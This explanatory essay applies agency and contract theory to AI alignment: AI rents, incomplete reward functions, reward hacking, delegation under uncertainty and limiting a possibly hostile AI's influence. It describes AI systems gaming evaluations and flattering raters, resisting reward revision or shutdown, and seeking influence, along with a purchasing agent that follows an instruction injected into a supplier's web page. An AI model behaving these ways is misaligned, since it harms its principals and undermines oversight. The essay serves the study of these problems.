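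### Why there is no general figure for AI rents

Carlier and Davidson warn that results in agency theory are brittle even where the principal knows all the options, because a small change in the assumptions can alter them completely. They quote a standard textbook, *Contract Theory*, on how few general results economists have found about the best form of contract. Applied work gets more precise answers by adding assumptions about a particular situation.

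The bonus example is brittle in this way. Success is worth 100, effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success to 0.8, and the agent cannot pay anything up front. Only the chance that the agent succeeds without effort varies in the table.

| Chance of success without effort | Best bonus | Principal expects | Agent's rent | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
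| 0.5 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.55 | None | 55 | 0 | 15 |

The rent rises as luck becomes more important, then drops to zero. At 0.55, the agent would need a bonus of 40 to make an effort. That would cost the principal 32 on average and add only 25 to the expected result, so the principal accepts an idle agent. Between the last two rows, the agency loss hardly changes, while the rent falls from 16.7 to zero. This difference is important for Christiano's scenario because the rent is what an agent could save.

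Carlier and Davidson conclude that nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI rents will be, because it will depend on the task and many other details. A commenter on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* dismisses this sort of argument as a generic excuse for ignoring a literature, since no literature can explore every combination of assumptions. That complaint would be fair if the untested assumptions were minor, but with AI they include how often a system that has not done the work will appear to have done it, which is the number that changes the rent in the table. The models' brittleness equally weakens any case for enormous rents that relies on agency theory.

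Some broad tendencies may still hold. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI systems take on more complex and opaque tasks, or if their intelligence makes them harder to monitor. They expect competition to lower rents. Copying an AI system is much easier than teaching one person what another knows, so a principal could auction a job among many systems and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. This would help less if the bidders were copies of one another, since they would have the same incentive problem and might find it easy to coordinate. Choosing among systems from different developers would offer more protection.

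Carlier and Davidson originally claimed in their post that agents *will* get some rents whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. After a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model with both features and no rent, they changed the claim to AI agents *could* get some. In 2020 they knew of no work on rent extraction by AI agents, but they thought economists could make progress by modelling the most relevant factors. Rauba and colleagues have since made a start by applying the idea of agency loss to teams of AI agents.

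### What would count as evidence

The case that agency theory does not refute these scenarios is strong. It is weakest where it relies on the scarcity of certain papers, such as papers on principals who are less rational than their agents. Carlier and Davidson mention extensive searching and conversations with contract theorists but do not describe how they searched, so a reader cannot easily check what they missed. Their point about accidents does not depend on the search, because the standard models plainly assume that principals know their agents' options. They also observe that most models assume enforceable contracts and paid agents.

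None of this makes either scenario likely. If agency models cannot represent a revolt by influence-seeking systems, they cannot support a prediction of one either. Christiano's case depends on what training produces, and he says he does not know how often it would produce influence-seekers. The accident scenario depends on a sudden jump in one system's abilities and on a disastrous option that its designers miss. Carlier's side conceded to Hanson that surprises on this scale would break with past experience, but said that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence might well cause such a break.

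Hanson suggested to Carlier and Davidson that people who think about strange futures should look for similarly strange cases in the past, and they proposed studying military security, since bodyguards have killed the kings and national leaders they protected. A guard who turns on his king resembles many AI scenarios more closely than an employee who shirks does. Historians could ask what made such betrayals more likely and how rulers protected themselves.

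Garfinkel's objection to the first part of Christiano's scenario also appeals to history. Since the Industrial Revolution, people seem to have relied on more and more proxies and optimised them more heavily, yet life has kept getting better. If optimising proxies were as destructive as Christiano fears, we should have seen some sign of it by now.

Garfinkel's trend is a good reason to doubt that proxies do harm in general, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when people can no longer correct them. For two centuries, people have been able to see when a measure was failing and replace it, and Christiano expects improvement to continue for as long as they can. The trend is therefore compatible with his scenario, but it doesn't support his prediction that the trend will end. Institutions that have handed much of their work to AI systems would provide better evidence. If they take longer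 and longer to notice that a measure has stopped tracking what they want, the trend is a poor guide to their future.

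## The view that an AI system's objective is an incomplete contract

Lawyers and economists have long studied a milder version of Christiano's problem with proxies. Every contract leaves something out, yet most business still gets done. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) ask what AI developers can learn from this.

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function to a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but people can rarely write one. For example, two parties who agree on the delivery of 100 pounds of peas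 next Tuesday for $200 presumably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but their agreement leaves out these exceptions. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit targets without finishing the race.

Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts also apply to rewards. Designers can't anticipate every situation, and trying to anticipate more takes time and money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify whether they were met, much as some rewards are useless because nobody knows how to make a system learn from them. People also leave gaps on purpose. The parties to a long contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, and a developer may release a system and revise its reward later, at the risk of harm in the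 meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat misspecified rewards as routine and look for the best incomplete reward.

### How human contracts survive their gaps

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person who signs a contract on the same terms will walk around the vase, because she knows that if she breaks it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added terms to her contract, and both sides could count on these when they signed. For example, she must not break things, and she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

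Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar outside support. They consider writing a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those same patients. The system would therefore have to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation against an action. Fines and lost business are hard to transfer to a machine, but guilt has a more natural counterpart, because a designer can attach a penalty to the system's own prediction that people would condemn an action.

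Prediction now looks like the easier half of the task. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can usually tell a user that a removal worker should not break the vase. But a system may not act on this knowledge, and the 2018 paper offers no tested method for ensuring that it does. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) fairly describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework.

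LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, give a reason to prefer learned norms to written rules. An optimiser under explicit constraints tends to end up at the edge of what they allow, as a profit-maximising company may go to the limit of the law, so a small mistake in a rule can lead to real harm. Their mathematical result about this tendency covers linear problems, and they concede that it does not hold in general. They add that deep neural networks can represent knowledge that people cannot reduce to a short list of rules. However, a network that learned norms from examples can be wrong about cases unlike those examples, and its mistakes are harder to find than mistakes in a written rule.

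### What the economic results imply for training

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it pursues a reward that differs from what people want, as existing systems do. A strongly strategic system might also manipulate people, rewrite its own reward or resist shutdown.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" draws its first lesson for existing systems from the economics of property rights. When a contract cannot cover everything, somebody needs authority over whatever it leaves out. Economists have shown that joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose uncontracted decisions matter most. If that party is the agent, the principal may do best by selling the firm to the agent. The equivalent of ownership for an AI system would be a reward based on the overall results of an activity. A system that tags photographs on a social network could be judged on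 the network's growth, advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as on its tags. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the offence probably hurt the company on all these broader measures.

The lesson has limited use, however, because the full equivalent of selling the firm would be to give the system people's true values. Designers could not do that in the first place, and advertising revenue is only another proxy for those values.

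The multitask result, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, is that an employer who rewards the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. AI developers can likewise be wise to weaken a reward that they could easily strengthen. A self-driving car with a large reward for speed may neglect to accommodate other drivers, which is much harder to score.

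*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) restates the result for AI training. Suppose the principal gives some quality a weight of *w*, and the evaluation gives it *r*. Let λ be the share of the agent's behaviour that depends on the evaluation, while the rest follows aims the agent has internalised from the principal. The agent then acts as if the quality had a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

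For example, a coding assistant has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which its developer measures, and security, which the developer does not measure. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the developer gives both a weight of 1. The assistant does best when the last unit of effort is equally valuable for both, which with square roots means spending effort in proportion to the square of the weight it gives each. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is 1, the assistant's weights are 1 for tests and 0.5 for security, so it spends 80 units on tests and 20 on security.

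| Reward for tests (*r*) | Share driven by evaluation (λ) | Effort on tests | Effort on security | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 |

Tripling the reward for tests improves the test results and makes the product worse. The tripled reward does little harm in the last row, because the assistant has absorbed most of what the principal wants.

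Dropping the test reward would restore the even split, like the teacher's fixed salary. But this works only because the assistant in the example always spends 100 units of effort. In practice, a system also needs the reward to learn to do the job at all. The example also assumes that the two qualities compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks can instead be complements, meaning that effort on one makes the other easier. If careful testing also exposes security holes, rewarding it helps with both.

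A single overall grade would cause no distortion if it reflected every quality in the right proportion, so Wang and Huang go too far in claiming that some distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work it covers. They reply that one number cannot carry enough information about many qualities. That is true, but an agent that maximised such a grade would still do what the principal wanted. The distortion comes from qualities that evaluators cannot see or that they misjudge. For example, people who rate AI answers may struggle to distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, and training on their ratings then encourages flattery. Wang and Huang's formula predicts this pattern, but they only propose experiments to test its predictions and report none.

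The lessons for strongly strategic systems are more speculative, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. One concerns the difference between the right to decide and the knowledge needed to decide well. An agent that expects an informed boss to overrule it has less reason to learn about the job, so the boss may gain by staying uninformed. People who hold an AI system's off switch need information to use it sensibly, but a system that expects them to use the switch may gather less information or share less of what it has. Designers therefore have to weigh better oversight against its effect on the system's behaviour.

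Another lesson comes from the economist Michael Spence's work on signalling, which shows that employers can use education to identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, provided it is sufficiently harder for less able workers to obtain. Similarly, human intervention should hinder a badly aligned system more than a well-aligned one, so a willingness to ask for help might be a sign of alignment. But a system could ask often about harmless choices and never about important ones. Economists who design rules for agents with unknown preferences face a similar difficulty.

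When a contract turns out to require the wrong action, the agent may demand payment to renegotiate it, and the original terms affect how much the agent can demand. A powerful AI system might similarly resist being given a better reward, because behaving well under the new reward would score badly on the old one. Designers should therefore plan for later revisions when they write the first reward. They might also make the system uncertain about its true reward, so that human corrections are useful to it.

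### Whether an AI system has interests

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that delegating to an AI system causes losses because instructions are incomplete, the system uses information its principal never sees, and the principal sees results but not the steps behind them. They say these losses occur even though the system has no interests and does not want leisure, perks or an empire, as a human manager might.

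Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The agent gains nothing from this, so a bonus for good purchasing would not have helped. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend monitoring and built-in limits instead.

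Other researchers model AI systems as if they had preferences, without claiming that the systems want anything. Economists often treat people and firms this way, because a model can predict choices without describing what produces them. Wang and Huang defend their formula on these grounds. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives an AI agent a discount factor for future rewards but says the number does not represent a feeling. The approach requires only that a system's choices be coherent enough for some set of preferences to summarise them and help predict the next one.

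The two positions imply different behavior. If a system has no interests, its failures should come from its instructions, its inputs and the limits of its ability, and failures on unrelated tasks should not tend toward the same outcome. The purchasing agent, for example, should stop failing once the supplier's text is removed. If the system acts as if it had preferences, its choices in one setting should help predict its choices in another, even where its instructions are neutral. It might also look for another route to a preferred outcome when one is blocked. If the preferences also motivate it, a suitable offer should make it work harder.

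There is evidence that language models make coherent choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, described models' stated preferences more accurately as the models grew. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models perform the tasks they chose. The models were usually more inclined to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

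These results support the as-if approach, but it is unclear what a model loses by performing a task it would not have chosen. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, which Wang and colleagues had to correct for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model's version and the subject. It recommends using the results to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

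*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences act as motives. Seven models chose between outcomes such as government policies or lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted about 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if their work won. Other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

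This favours Darapaneni and colleagues' view of incentive pay, at least for short writing tasks and for promises that the models may have treated as fiction. But models may still prefer some tasks to others, as those in Wang and colleagues' experiments did without any offer of payment. Even if bonuses do not make a system work harder, a principal still has to find out which jobs it will avoid.

### The developer's power to shape motives

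An employer mostly takes a worker's motives as given and changes the consequences of the worker's choices. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) observes that property rights make theft less profitable than trade without making people less greedy. By contrast, an AI developer can try to remove the greed itself. Critics of the contract analogy can therefore argue that there is no independent party to contract with. Training on the reward function helps create whatever interests the system has, so the system does not weigh that reward function against interests it already had. If the result is bad, the developer can retrain the system to try to change those interests, an option an employer does not have with a worker.

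Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difficulty themselves and call it a "seemingly critical difference". They answer that the system gets its goal from the reward as written, which may not match what people want. Once training has begun, the system and its designer may pursue different goals, and each can gain at the other's expense.

Their answer shows that a developer can specify the wrong motives. Training may also fail to produce the motives a developer did specify. Christiano fears this kind of failure when he describes systems that score well because they seek influence. Wang and colleagues give milder possible examples. The models they studied preferred to keep tedious tasks short, even though developers often reward models for doing such tasks. The researchers also found no obvious reason in training for the models' aversion to real-estate work. Some overlooked feature of training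 may explain these preferences, but a developer who cannot tell where a preference came from does not have precise control over it.

This reply also shows a limit of the contract analogy. An incomplete contract explains the difference between what a principal wants and what she wrote down, but if a system learned something other than what the reward specified, a complete reward function would not have prevented it. Professional education may be a closer comparison, because it shapes people's motives without fully determining them. Employers also shape motives to some extent, through training and company culture, so they differ from developers mainly in degree.

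In the coding example, successful shaping would lower λ. With a test reward of 3, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 recovers nearly all the lost value. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing a system's behaviour under evaluation with its behaviour elsewhere, but that works only if the system correctly tells the two settings apart.

### Several principals with conflicting aims

Even a developer with perfect control over an AI system's motives would have to decide whose aims it should serve. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats this choice as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and unequal information. He uses "shareholders" broadly for those who build, deploy, regulate or use an AI system, and "stakeholders" for those it affects. The two groups overlap, but he expects the most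 serious conflicts where they do not.

Suppose the coding assistant's developer cares only about tests and its customers care only about security. If 80% of the effort goes to tests and 20% to security, the developer gets 8.9 out of 10 and the customers get 4.5. An even split gives each side 7.1. Measuring security perfectly would let the developer achieve any split it liked, but it would not determine which split was right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already drawn a similar lesson from welfare economics, that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, so some people's values will inevitably lose out.

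In predictive policing, conflicts between principals make the other problems worse. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police chose to patrol. Heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests, so the software directs more officers there, and the residents have the least power to correct this.

LaCroix claims that, between humans, differing values are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem. Economists would agree that they are not sufficient. In the original bonus example, the agent dislikes effort, but a principal who can see the effort pays 10 for it and keeps the full 70.

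The claim that differing values are not necessary is more debatable. LaCroix reasons that an agent with the same aims as its principal may still do something the principal does not want because the two have different information. Economists might call this a coordination problem, since the agent would do what the principal wanted if it knew what that was. In the bonus example, hidden effort by itself causes no loss if the agent does not mind working, because the agent then has no reason to idle and earns no rent.

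LaCroix does not extend the claim to AI. He holds that an AI system has no inherent values, so it does not start out in conflict with its principal. But because nobody can specify its objective completely and correctly, a misaligned objective can be enough to create an agency problem. The contrast with people is less sharp than he suggests, because he compares a realistic AI case with an ideal human case in which the principal can write an adequate contract, and real human contracts also have gaps. And if a principal could see everything an AI system was about to do and correct it without difficulty or expense, a bad objective would do as little harm as the worker's dislike of effort.

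LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because its objective was narrow and easy to formalise. A general-purpose system has to serve people who disagree about what it should do. LaCroix concludes that alignment requires continuing governance, including audits, public consultation and ways for affected people to challenge decisions.

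He goes too far when he says that, for sufficiently complex objectives, the degree of misalignment is impossible to measure in principle. He argues that a reliable measure of the gap would let designers build a better proxy. But people can often recognise a bad result without being able to write a formula for a good one. For example, an auditor can count wrongful arrests without a complete theory of justice.

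Disagreement among principals also limits how far social norms can complete an AI system's objective. The box carrier knows what to do about the vase because most people around her would agree. Where people disagree, a court may have to decide, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will need specialised legal institutions for this. Some philosophers hope that people who cannot agree on values could agree on a fair procedure for choosing a system's objective. LaCroix thinks this would reduce conflict over whose aims should count. But the chosen objective would still be a proxy, and the people affected might be unable to check how the system pursued it.

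## The view that delegation should be decided under uncertainty about capability and cooperativeness

The fourth view is that a principal can decide whether to delegate without knowing how capable an agent is or how well it will cooperate. She can weigh the benefit of delegating to a good agent against the harm a bad one would do, taking into account how likely each is. Hanson, Christiano and the writers on incomplete contracts disagree about what AI systems will be like as agents, but a hospital deciding this year whether an AI system should read its scans has to choose before they agree.

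Economists have long studied when a principal should leave a decision to a better-informed agent. But Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the classic models assume the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. With an AI system she may not know this, and she may know even less about what such systems will be able to do in a few years.

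### How far forecasts of capability disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts. The experts estimated when a commercially available AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

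The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly an AI that a developer would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

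Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and the panel's milestone requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. Wording alone can move an answer by decades. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference.

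There are reasons to doubt both forecasts. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already reported a figure of 3.1 hours, which suggests the panel was too cautious, at least about software. The AI Futures forecast relies heavily on a later report in which METR estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

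The AI Futures forecasts have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company using it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their views had barely changed. Brendan Halstead, who was new to the forecasts, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Three months later, he was among those who thought a superhuman researcher was likely in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but kept the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worried that some people were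 overreacting.

A principal can't eliminate her uncertainty by picking an expert she trusts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

Opinions about cooperativeness are at least as scattered, though surveys measure them less directly. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median 10% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and about a quarter of them gave 25% or more. Portfolio notes that only about a tenth of the people invited replied. The answers also mix doubts about what AI will want with doubts about what it will be able to do.

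### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann and colleagues describe an agent by its accuracy, values and reach. Accuracy is how good the agent's beliefs are, and reach is the range of decisions and options open to it, which may differ from its principal's. Accuracy and reach are both parts of capability, and values correspond to cooperativeness.

In the first example, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box contains a payoff of −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, which she gets if she opens it. If she decides for herself, she will always open it because the average payoff is 2.

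She could instead leave the decision to Bob. Before deciding, he looks into a different box and learns one amount that is not in hers. If he sees the 8, for instance, hers must contain −5 or 3, which average −1, so he should leave it shut. But Bob may be biased. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that he values opening the box either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which.

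| Who decides | When they open the box | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Always | 2.00 |
| Unbiased Bob | Unless he has seen the 8 elsewhere | 2.33 |
| Eager Bob (+4) | Always | 2.00 |
| Reluctant Bob (−3) | Only if he has seen the −5 elsewhere | 1.83 |

Eager Bob ignores what he has learned and does what Alice would have done. Reluctant Bob is worse for Alice because he passes up good bets. The two average 1.92, so Alice should keep the decision if she is sure Bob is biased.

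The example becomes more useful if she is unsure. Let *p* be the chance that Bob is unbiased. Delegating is better when

2.33*p* + 1.92(1 − *p*) > 2.00, and so *p* > 0.20.

Delegating to an unbiased Bob leaves Alice 0.33 better off, while delegating to a biased one leaves her 0.08 worse off. She should therefore delegate if she sees more than a 20% chance that Bob is unbiased, even if he is probably biased. A small bias would not hurt her. If the value Bob placed on opening the box differed from hers by less than 1, he would make the same decisions as an unbiased Bob.

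Alice may also doubt Bob's capability. Suppose he has only an even chance of managing to look into the other box. If he fails, an unbiased Bob is worth 2.00, the same as Alice alone. A biased Bob who fails is worth only 1.00 on average, since the reluctant version never opens anything. With both doubts, Alice should delegate only if the chance that Bob is unbiased exceeds 76%. The two doubts compound because an agent who may know no more than Alice offers less benefit to offset the risk of bias.

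Herrmann and colleagues rank Alice and Bob by errors minus gains rather than by expected payoffs. A missed gain worsens this score twice, because it adds to the errors and is absent from the gains. In this example, the score makes Bob look far worse than Alice, though he is nearly as good. The total they give for Bob's gains also differs from the total in their table.

The score gives the wrong answer in their next example. Alice's box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob again learns one amount that is not inside, but he cares only about the square root of any gain or loss, so losing 400 is only twice as bad for him as losing 100. He charges 50, and Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should hire him. But on average his decisions bring her only 22.9 before the fee, so hiring him would lose her 27.1. Their broader point is still right, because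 she would gain by hiring this misaligned expert for any fee below 22.9.

The options available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or values. Suppose Alice meets three kinds of box equally often, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last kind shut and expects 0.67 per box. Bob has the same information and values, but he meets five kinds equally often, including two that Alice can't reach, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. He expects 1.90 per box. If Alice delegates to Bob, he could keep up to 1.23 per box for himself and still leave her better off than working alone. Herrmann and colleagues add that even an agent trying to harm Alice could be worth using, if his worst options were better for her than her own best ones.

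Greater reach can also do harm. If the fifth kind of box gave Alice −5, and Bob opened it because he gained from it, she would expect −0.10 per box. An AI system with access to a company's email and bank account can do many things that the company would never have done, and some of them may, like opening this box, benefit the system but harm the company.

Reach is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Alice needs to know which boxes Bob will meet, and the earlier cases of unaware principals show how easily she could overlook one. She can assign some probability to a disaster she can't describe, as Carlier and Davidson suggested. But if the disaster would reduce her payoff by 1,000, a 1 in 800 chance of it is enough to wipe out the benefit of Bob's reach. Nobody can confidently estimate a chance that small for a new AI system.

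### Why delegating every decision is different

So far, Alice has been choosing whether to delegate one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues say that she *values* Bob if, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by letting him choose as by choosing for herself. This is a much stricter standard than requiring Bob to do well on average.

Even if Bob shares Alice's values, she must trust his judgement completely. If she learned that he expected an option to be worth at least 10, she would have to expect at least 10 too. Herrmann and colleagues take this result from earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and others, and their Theorem 3.4 extends it to agents whose values may differ from Alice's. She values Bob only if learning his beliefs and values, whatever they turned out to be, would lead her to prefer the same option as he does from any pair. His preference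 may differ from hers only where she would be indifferent between the two options.

The reason is that "every decision" includes decisions in which Bob's good qualities are useless. Say Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival has bribed him. In most of her business, the skill of an honest Bob easily makes up for this risk. But suppose she has to choose between two contracts that are equally good unless the rival has bribed Bob, in which case one of them costs her 100. An honest Bob can't help her here, because the contracts are then equally good, and a bribed Bob picks the bad one. If she can tell which contract that is, she loses 1 on average by delegating and gains nothing. The proof constructs a decision like this for any disagreement that has a nonzero chance of occurring. It assumes that Alice can combine any two options into a third that follows one of them if some event happens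 and the other if it doesn't.

Herrmann and colleagues think the theorem helps explain why full automation might be unwise. It shows that nobody can expect an imperfectly aligned agent to be the better choice in every possible decision, but it doesn't measure how much is lost in the exceptions. Alice loses 1 on average when she meets the awkward pair of contracts, and she may never meet them. A company that gave nearly all its decisions to a slightly misaligned system could still do very well. To argue against full automation, one would also have to show that the decisions the system gets wrong are common or cause large losses.

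Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are perfectly consistent decision-makers, though they admit that real AI systems may have circular preferences. This is less of a weakness than it appears. Alice's own preferences are consistent, so an AI with circular preferences must disagree with her somewhere, and that disagreement would make delegating every decision to it fail too.

Alice can tolerate a good deal of disagreement if she delegates a narrower range of decisions. Suppose she delegates only bets on rain, using a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and whose price she doesn't know in advance. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob is a good but timid forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. Below 40 cents he buys the ticket, as she would. Above 60 cents neither of them would buy. Between those prices, he buys only if it is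 going to rain. At 45 cents, for example, Alice would expect to make 5 cents by herself and 27.5 cents through Bob.

Alice never does worse by delegating to Bob, whatever the price, even though they still disagree. If she heard him say 60%, she would know that rain was certain and want to buy at 90 cents, while he would refuse. But without his forecast she wouldn't have bought at that price either, so his refusal leaves her no worse off than deciding alone.

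### What to reveal to an AI that may be hostile

A principal can also limit an agent's influence without excluding it entirely. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, work out how to do this when the agent might be an enemy. In their model, a hospital must decide which patients to give a risky treatment. Its payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs the treatment, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The hospital knows from its records what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones.

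The hospital can tell the AI about another trait of its patients, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats, and ask how that trait relates to their need for treatment. It then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. A helpful AI reports the truth. A hostile AI also knows the truth and tries to do as much damage as possible, but its answer has to be consistent with the hospital's records or the hospital will catch it lying.

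Suppose 40% of patients need treatment. Without AI, the hospital does best by treating nobody, which gets it 0, since treating everyone would get it 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The hospital then reveals to an AI a trait that 40% of its patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, a helpful AI reports this, and the hospital gets 0.4. In the worst case, the trait is just as informative but the AI is hostile. It reports that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the 40% in the hospital's records. So the hospital treats the 60% of patients without the trait, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

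| Share of patients with the trait | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No trait revealed | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

A trait that few patients have limits the damage a hostile AI can do, because the hospital can check the AI's claims about everyone else against the records. If 10% of patients have the trait, the AI can still get the hospital to treat those 10% wrongly. To get the other 90% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them needed treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, but according to the records only 40% needed it. The same check protects the hospital whenever fewer than 20% of patients have the trait.

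When more than 20% of patients have the trait, a hostile AI can choose which of the two groups the hospital treats, and it will choose the larger one. The possible loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.4 at that threshold. If 30% of patients have the trait, the hospital could end up treating the other 70%, of whom only one in seven would need it, and would get 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. When less than a third of all patients need treatment, a hostile AI can't mislead the hospital about the larger group even if the trait is as common as the need for treatment. For instance, if 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will risk mistreating at most 10%, it can reveal a single trait that picks out 10% of its patients, or several rarer traits that together pick out no more than 10%.

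Fudenberg and Liang use the term "efficient frontier" for the choices that no other choice beats in both the best and worst cases. With 40% of patients needing treatment, the hospital can at first improve its best case by 0.1 for every 0.1 it adds to its possible loss. Once the best case reaches 0.2, each further 0.1 adds 0.2 to the possible loss, and the hospital can get this rate only by choosing at random between revealing a trait that 40% of patients have and one that just under 20% have. An even chance of each gives 0.3 on average in the best case and −0.4 in the worst, which is better than revealing a trait that 30% have. If the hospital weights the best and worst cases by the chance that the AI is helpful or hostile, it should reveal the 40% trait when the chance of hostility is below a third. Between a third and a half, it should reveal the trait that just under 20% have. Above a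 half, it should reveal nothing.

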